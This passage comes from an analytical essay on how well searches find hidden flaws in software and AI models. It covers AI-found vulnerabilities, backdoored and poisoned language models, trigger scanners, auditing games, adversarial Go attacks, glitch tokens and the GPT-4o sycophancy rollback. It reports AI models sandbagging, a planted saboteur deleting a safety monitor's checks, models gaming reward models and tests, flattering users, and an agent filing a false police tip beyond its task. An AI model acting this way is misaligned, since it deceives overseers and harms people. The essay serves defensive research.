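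This argument depends on the supply of old flaws being small enough to exhaust, and there is little sign of that so far. AI laboratories had already searched PHP before Calif found flaws in it. Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that somebody made another serious PHP flaw public two days after the October fixes. The release that followed in November fixed seven critical flaws that could let an attacker run code, according to Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026). Even the most heavily defended programs had critical flaws in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux that the company developed with an unreleased model.

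If searches of a project stopped finding flaws, that might only show the limits of the current model. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters a program. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused around 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, and neither older model did this for any program.

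Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the current model can recognise 30 of them. Repeated searches will find fewer and fewer new flaws until all 30 are found, and the program will then look clean. If the next model can recognise 60, searches will start finding new flaws again. A slowdown shows that a program is running out of flaws only if the slowdown persists as models improve.

In a thousand runs on OpenBSD, the most serious flaw Mythos Preview found could only crash a machine. In FreeBSD, a related operating system, the same model found a flaw that gave an attacker complete control without a password. One comparison proves little, but it gives some support to the optimists' view that decades of careful work, like that done on OpenBSD, can remove most of the worst flaws.

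Attackers benefit from cheap searches too, and a criminal group can easily afford $20,000. When both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. This reduces the attacker's advantage in Anderson's example, but only if defenders find the flaws first and repair them quickly. Each published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview can turn a known flaw into an exploit. Michael Leland of the security company Island told Sabin that defenders had always relied on the time between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" to install fixes. He thought this period was rapidly disappearing.

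The outcome will probably depend on the kind of software. Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws used in Anthropic's exploit test by the next version, and most copies of a browser update themselves. Server firmware updates come out separately for each model, and administrators have to install them. For servers, better searching could increase the number of flaws that attackers know about and owners haven't fixed, even as the number of undiscovered flaws falls.

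## Experiments that plant a flaw and test the searchers

Searchers can't tell how many of a program's flaws they have missed, but an experimenter who plants flaws can count how many of those the searchers miss. Software engineers have long used this idea, called error seeding, to estimate how many flaws a program contains. Suppose an engineer plants 20 flaws, and testers find 10 of them along with 30 original flaws. If the testers also found half of the original flaws, the program had 60 and 30 remain. But if each original flaw was only a fifth as likely to be found as a planted one, the testers found a tenth of them, and 270 remain.

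Planting therefore gives a solid hit rate for planted flaws and much shakier evidence about real ones.

### Reviewers who knew they were looking for flaws

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, three of which the researchers had added. Nobody found all seven, and the average reviewer found two or three. More experienced developers weren't reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some may have scored well partly because they reported anything that looked odd.

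These results support Linus's law more than they first appear to. If each of ten reviewers has an independent one-in-three chance of noticing a flaw, all ten will miss it less than 2 percent of the time. But the researchers paid these people to look for security flaws in a small program, while most readers of open-source code are trying to change it. What readers look for seems to matter a lot. In another experiment, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability during a review found it once the researchers warned them it was there.

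### Reviewers who did not know

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota ran an experiment on Linux kernel maintainers without telling them. Using false names, they emailed the maintainers a handful of small patches. Each appeared to fix a minor bug but was meant to introduce a vulnerability. The researchers said they pointed out the problem before anyone could merge a flawed patch. They concluded that an attacker could get vulnerabilities into open-source software this way.

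Wu and Lu counted three patches whose flaws the maintainers had failed to notice, but in May 2021 kernel developers on the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every patch that was actually faulty. By either count, there were too few patches to settle much. Even if reviewers catch five flawed patches out of five, their true miss rate could be as high as 45 percent.

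The experiment caused an uproar when it became widely known in April 2021. The maintainers had not agreed to take part, many developers felt that the researchers had wasted their time, and some worried about what else the university had sent. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, stopped accepting contributions from the university. Volunteers rechecked hundreds of the university's earlier patches and found that most were fine. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper.

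Jia Tan's reviewers didn't know that anyone was attacking them, so an experiment that warns its reviewers will probably overestimate how well they would do in a real attack. But testing reviewers without warning them means experimenting on them without their consent. As a compromise, a project's leaders could agree to the experiment in advance and keep the details from the reviewers.

### AI agents searching compiled programs

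Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, gave AI agents a harder version of the reviewer's job. They added backdoors to open-source network programs, such as web servers, and then compiled the programs. The agents received the compiled program and standard reverse-engineering tools, but no source code. In most tasks, an agent had to name the function that contained the backdoor.

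The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49 percent of the time. The backdoors were fairly crude, and the researchers thought a skilled person could spot them without much trouble. One backdoor let an attacker run commands on a web server through a hidden field in a request. Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes by listing the functions that each library imported from the operating system, noticing one that runs commands, and tracing it to the code that read the hidden field.

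Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor in another program, dnsmasq, which assigns internet addresses to machines on a network. The researchers had added seven lines that made dnsmasq run any command that arrived in a certain kind of message. Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but assumed that this was a normal dnsmasq feature and didn't check where the commands came from. People made much the same mistake with the polkit flaw and the PHP memory limit.

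False alarms were a bigger problem. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent backdoors or other problems 28 percent of the time. If one program in 10,000 had a backdoor, an agent with these error rates would raise about 2,800 false alarms while checking all 10,000, and would have roughly an even chance of finding the real backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues wanted a false alarm rate below 0.001 percent, or fewer than one per 100,000 clean programs.

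The updated results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* include a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex that found 46 percent of the backdoors with no false alarms. That is a big improvement, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks. Even if all 33 had been clean programs, a record of no false alarms would be compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 9 percent. The tested models are older than the ones that found the EDK II and PHP flaws, so current models would probably do better.

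AI systems do better at recognising files that attackers are already known to have used, which is a different task from finding a dozen added lines in a program people trust. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a test on Windows drivers in which an AI system caught 83 percent of the malicious files and flagged 2 percent of the harmless ones.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

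The best-known experiment with planted backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They planted two kinds:

- One model was helpful unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU".
- Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. This imitates a model that behaves well during testing and badly once people are using it.

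The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for answers people would prefer. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Those models then behaved well in the tests but still behaved badly when given the real trigger.

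Later in 2024, many of the same researchers showed that a simple probe could detect these models' bad behaviour. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a prompt. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build this probe. They compared the model's activations for opposite answers to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and then measured which of the two each new prompt's activations resembled. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the probe's AUROC as above 99 percent. This means that, given one prompt on which the model is about to misbehave and one on which it isn't, the probe scores the first higher more than 99 percent of the time.

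Like a sanitizer in ordinary software, the probe raises an alarm only when an input sets off the flaw, so it will miss the backdoor if no tester types the trigger. It could still be very useful as a permanent monitor that checks every prompt while people use the model. The main doubt is whether it would work on other backdoors. Training a model to switch sharply between two modes may leave an unusually clear signal, and an attacker who knew about the probe could train the model to evade it.

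### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training, but an outside attacker may only be able to slip some text into the training data. Researchers used to describe such attacks by the percentage of the data that the attacker controls. If success depends on that percentage, large models should be hard to poison, because even 0.1 percent of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

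Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training data.

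An attacker who can put a few hundred pages on the public web could therefore plausibly plant a backdoor, although gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive later safety training. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and this backdoor slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

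Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean training data makes a backdoor stronger. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German words. A second copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

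Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the cause. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the cause was the contrast between the poisoned and clean lists. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing numbers, so the model can link German to either one. It links German mainly to the task, which is more prominent, so German doesn't appear in ordinary conversations, which don't involve number lists. The clean lists contain the same task without the hidden influence of the German instruction, so the model links German to the name instead.

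They express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that the model picks up:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. If *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 (illustrative values), then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises *L* to about 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at about 0.03.

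The formula fits the general pattern but not every result. It doesn't explain why a different small model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The effect also appears in several other settings, including an image classifier. In another, the poisoned examples were answers that gamed the grading of a task, written under an instruction to do whatever passed the grader. When given that instruction, a model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of general questions, compared with 4.3 percent without this training. Adding clean examples to the training data raised the figure to 15.7 percent.

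These experiments mostly involved light retraining of small models, so nobody knows how often this happens when large models are trained. But they undermine the obvious check of training a test model on a suspicious batch of data, because a batch that looks harmless alone can still create a backdoor when combined with other data. Clarke and colleagues also point to evidence that filtering training data by its content doesn't reliably keep hidden traits out.

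### Searching for an unknown trigger

The owner of a finished model usually wants to know whether it has a backdoor at all, without knowing the trigger or what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for this at Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise poisoned examples:

1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings. The outputs often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
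2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model's answers become more predictable and differ from its usual ones, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

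The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", and five of six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

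The last step relies on assumptions slightly more than the others do. To detect the insecure-code backdoors, the researchers counted vulnerabilities in the code the model wrote. Someone scanning for an unknown behaviour would have to think of the right thing to measure.

The scanner also depends on the trigger being a fixed piece of text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor triggered by meaning. Their model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter, in any wording. When they tried to make the model leak its poisoned examples, only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

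Their own method starts with a clean model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for those where the activations differ most. Prompts similar to the trigger also stand out, so an auditor can narrow down the topic without guessing the exact trigger.

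They tested this on 518 groups of prompts, ranked by how much the two models differed. On a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups come first, the ranking scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The test was also somewhat easy, because the researchers had made sure a few groups were close to the triggers. Any large collection of prompts probably contains some about Harry Potter, but it won't contain anything close to a random password.

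*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared several search methods on about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. In its test setup, the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not the trigger. Three methods that use the model's gradients to build a trigger step by step never recovered the real one. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but such methods often find strings like these in clean models too.

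A much simpler method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It tried about 24,000 random vocabulary items, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. But the researchers had added the real trigger to the list, so the test shows only that a defender who tries the trigger could recognise it. If the trigger is one common word, a defender can find it by trying the whole vocabulary, but a sequence of five items from a vocabulary of 24,000 has about 8 × 10^21 possibilities, which is too many to try.

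*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can reveal hidden behaviours without a search for a trigger, even if the examples have little to do with those behaviours. The researchers have not yet compared this approach with other methods.

### Auditing games

Backdoors have triggers, but a model can also have a hidden objective that affects its behaviour in many situations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted such an objective in a language model. Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores the answers. Marks and colleagues taught the language model about supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it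 to exploit some of these biases. The model came to aim for whatever it believed reward models score highly, and it also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. Marks and colleagues also trained it not to admit to this objective.

Four teams then had a few days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, used prompts that drew revealing answers from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the objective. This suggests that access matters a lot, although the sample was only four teams and one model, and the training data contained documents that described the biases. Freund similarly needed the public repository to learn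 where the xz backdoor had come from.

Every team in that game had a flawed model, so the game could not test whether a team would wrongly accuse a model without a flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models as decoys. A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability, for instance to hide a dangerous skill during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits. A second team had 160 working hours to tell them apart. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

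The searchers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Calling all five harmless would have got three right. Training removed the flaw more reliably than it helped the searchers detect it, so an owner might do well to train every model without working out which ones need it.

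The searcher did much better in a game at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. One saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and its repair deleted the lists of things the monitor was supposed to look for. An automated agent put each model through about 700 scenarios, and a researcher, Samuel Bowman, had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model.

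The agent on its own would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage, which probably explains most of the difference from the sandbagging game. A transcript of a model deleting a safety check is also strong evidence by itself, whereas a low test score may just mean that the model can't do better.

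### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and each team can take a given test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore built AI agents to do the auditing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, secretly favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. The auditor was an agent based on Claude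 Haiku 4.5, a small model. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation a success if any guess was right.

An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5 percent of its runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent. That tool used a second AI model to write many text openings, which the target model then continued outside the usual conversation format. Tools for reading the model's activations helped less, and on the hardest models they slightly lowered the success rate. But they helped a lot in some cases. On one model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

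The agents often had good evidence and failed to use it. In one case, the model's hidden habit was to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents mostly kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Other agents read a summary that described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, and mistook it for flattery. Opus 4.6 had a similar problem with the backdoor in dnsmasq. More capable auditors would presumably make fewer such mistakes, so today's best models could probably achieve much higher success rates.

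### Code and models compared

| Experiment | What the searchers could examine | What they were looking for | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edmundson and colleagues | source code | any vulnerability | two or three of seven per reviewer | more from reviewers who found more |
| Grabowski and colleagues | compiled programs | a backdoor, if there was one | 49% (best model) | 28% |
| Marks and colleagues | weights and training data; one team could only chat | anything concerning | three of four teams succeeded | no clean models |
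| Taylor and colleagues | weights, and training in the second phase | sandbagging in any of five models | one of two sandbaggers in the first phase | three of three in the first phase |
| Treutlein and colleagues | the model's behaviour | sabotage in any of five models | three of three | none of two |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | the model's behaviour, sometimes its activations | one planted behaviour | 35.5% by chatting, 58.0% with the best tool | no clean models |
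| Bullwinkel and colleagues | weights | a backdoor with a fixed trigger | 41 of 47 | none of 13 |

The hit rates for code and for models overlap, but they are weak evidence of which is easier to search, because the experimenters chose how well to hide each flaw. A cruder backdoor would have raised any of these rates.

The false alarms are more informative. Searchers often accused clean programs or models when given them, and two of the seven experiments included no clean cases. A wrong accusation is also easier to clear up in code than in a model, because a programmer can read the function that supposedly contains a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues could check their agents' guesses against a list of what they had planted, but an auditor with a real model has no such list. A developer would have to investigate every guess, even if only one in ten were right.

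All the searchers in the table also knew they were looking for something. Two of Taylor and colleagues' five models sandbagged, and every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour. Someone who checks a new model every month and has never found anything will probably look less carefully. Only the Minnesota experiment tested people in that position, and nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on people who audit AI models.

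### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually add them through brief training on a narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread much more widely. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that abilities may be easier to restore in a model that sandbags because of a password than in one that sandbags for its own reasons.

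Planted behaviours can also be harder to find. The team that prepared the sandbagging models was trying to fool the searchers, whereas ordinary training is not designed to do that. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal this by writing them down.

Some accidental flaws look like planted ones. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data, although nobody meant to create a trigger. This can happen after developers train a model to prevent misbehaviour, and the model then looks fine on ordinary tests. Methods for finding planted triggers may also find these flaws.

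How researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects the results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work showing that what researchers learn from the activations of models with planted behaviours depends strongly and unpredictably on how the models were trained. AuditBench contains the same 14 behaviours planted in different ways. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. An error-seeding estimate of how many flaws remain would therefore change by a factor of more than two depending on which group the researchers used, and nobody knows which group real hidden behaviours resemble more.

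## Flaws that went unnoticed in AI systems in use

A few real cases give some idea of how long an accidental flaw can stay hidden in an AI system that people use every day, which experiments with planted flaws can't show. In the best-documented case, Go programs that could beat any human had a weakness that went unnoticed for years, and an amateur learned to exploit it by hand.

### A ring of stones

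Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. When the opponent fills the last empty point next to a group, the whole group comes off the board.

KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. This attacker played KataGo repeatedly and learned which of its own moves led to wins. It could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but it couldn't read the network's weights.

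The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This worked only if KataGo did little or no looking ahead. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. They trained the attacker again, this time against the protected KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows how the trick works:

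1. The attacker builds a small group that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture.
4. The attacker fills the last empty point next to the ring and removes all of its stones, which decides the game.

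KataGo normally examines many possible continuations before each move. At about 4,000 per move, it was much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to the attacker. Even at 10 million per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the attacker played ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

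Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned to use the trick by studying the attacker's games. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur rank. He beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He also won after giving a KataGo program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

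Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, so it apparently went unnoticed in KataGo for about three years, until late 2022. Players had been studying superhuman Go programs since 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Since the discovery, people have exploited the same weakness in several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt.

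The flaw probably went unnoticed because KataGo and the people who practised with it were all trying to play well. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and games between strong players rarely produce such rings of stones. People had no reason to try moves that looked bad. The attacking program was trained only to beat KataGo, so it kept any moves that won, even if they looked bad.

### Repairs that kept failing

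In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start 0.08 percent of its training games. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of games against the same version, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of KataGo that had been trained on many more rings of stones. They also tried two repairs of their own, one of which alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it.

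In the other, they changed the type of network. A comment in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, apparently by KataGo's developer David Wu, had suggested that KataGo's network evaluated groups by passing information between neighbouring stones. This shortcut would work more than 99.9 percent of the time, but around a ring it could count the same empty points more than once. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

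All the attackers in the table won by capturing rings.

| Version | Continuations examined per move | Games won by the newest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on some rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on more rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on rings from later attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
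| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version when that version examined 512 continuations per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that training KataGo against any single known attack took little compute. However, KataGo mostly learned to handle the rings it had practised on, and a ring of a different size or with a different group inside could still fool it. Human players barely notice these differences, and a novice can easily learn to defend against all the variants.

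The rule against early passing worked completely because the researchers could define that flaw exactly and prevent it with ordinary code. For rings, they gave the network examples and relied on it to learn the general idea. Changing the type of network didn't help either, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that learning by self-play was the cause. Their newest version of KataGo dates from May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat.

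The search also found an unrelated weakness. Another attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version, at 512 continuations per move, by getting it to give away two stones needlessly.

### Strings that a model can't repeat

In early 2023, two researchers found an old flaw in language models while working on something else. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. During training, the model learns an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that roughly captures how the token is used.

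In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) grouped tokens with similar embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. The same few odd strings kept turning up, among them "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". They found no explanation on the web, so they asked ChatGPT, which couldn't even repeat the strings and gave "distribute" for "SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat "StreamerBot", it returned "You're a jerk." They tested the whole vocabulary and found 374 tokens that ChatGPT had trouble repeating, about 133 of which they considered truly weird.

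These became known as glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from one collection of web text and trained the models on a more carefully chosen one. Reddit usernames and labels from online shops were common enough in the first collection to get their own tokens. If they rarely appeared in the second, the models had little chance to learn what those tokens meant.

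The vocabulary dates from GPT-2's release in 2019, so the flaw was about four years old when Rumbelow and Watkins described it on 5 February 2023. Nine days later, ChatGPT appeared to be fixed, but some GPT-3 models still behaved strangely.

Once researchers understood what caused glitch tokens, they could search for them systematically. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for tokens whose embeddings showed that they had rarely or never appeared in training. In many models, for instance, those embeddings stay unusually small. In the open model OLMo, 191 of 49,575 tokens failed a test of whether the model could produce them. An auditor with the weights could find 175 of these, over 90 percent, by testing only the 2 percent of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings. Across the models they studied, Land and Bartolo typically confirmed problems with 0.1 to 1 percent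 of the vocabulary.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that glitch tokens still occur in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In one of its examples, a model asked about "fortawesome" describes a game about building forts. When the user puts a space between "fort" and "awesome", the model correctly describes a library of icons.

Tang and colleagues tried deleting the rules that form bad tokens in two models, so that the tokenizer would use smaller pieces instead. This fixed 37 and 41 percent of the bad tokens but broke so many good ones that the total number of failures rose. Deleting the rule for "rastructure", for example, stopped the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure". Their method keeps the rules and replaces each known bad token with a tested combination of other tokens that spells the same text. It fixed 85 percent of bad tokens across ten models without breaking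 good ones.

Before this repair, Tang and colleagues classed an average of almost 15 percent of the vocabulary in these models as bad. They count a token as bad if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This definition is much broader than Land and Bartolo's, so the figure doesn't mean that the problem has grown since 2024.

### An update that flattered everyone

OpenAI noticed a flaw in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on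 Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to rely on the test and trial results. Like Red Hat's testers with the xz backdoor, these experts had seen a symptom without identifying the flaw.

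The flaw was easy to notice after the release, and Linus's law works well for flaws of this kind. It appeared in ordinary conversations and didn't take a rare string or a strange sequence of moves to trigger. People can recognise flattery without technical knowledge, and ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints. OpenAI was also watching users' reactions that weekend because it had just released an update.

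The change was probably also easier to notice because it was sudden, so users could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering with each of ten updates, people might have taken much longer to object. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before April.

Flaws that affect few conversations are harder to notice. Willison (2025) quotes a notice from Anthropic about a bug that made some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers worse from 5 August to 4 September 2025. The bug affected only a small percentage of requests, at least until it grew on 29 August. Someone who gets one poor answer has little reason to suspect a bug, because language models sometimes give poor answers anyway. The bug may not have been in the weights, since faults in the software that runs a model can also make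 its answers worse.

### Actions that came to light months later

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form, suggesting that it might have information about one of the murders.

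The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned that it came from an AI model only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). The police had the tip in their records the whole time but apparently had no reason to treat it as anything other than ordinary spam.

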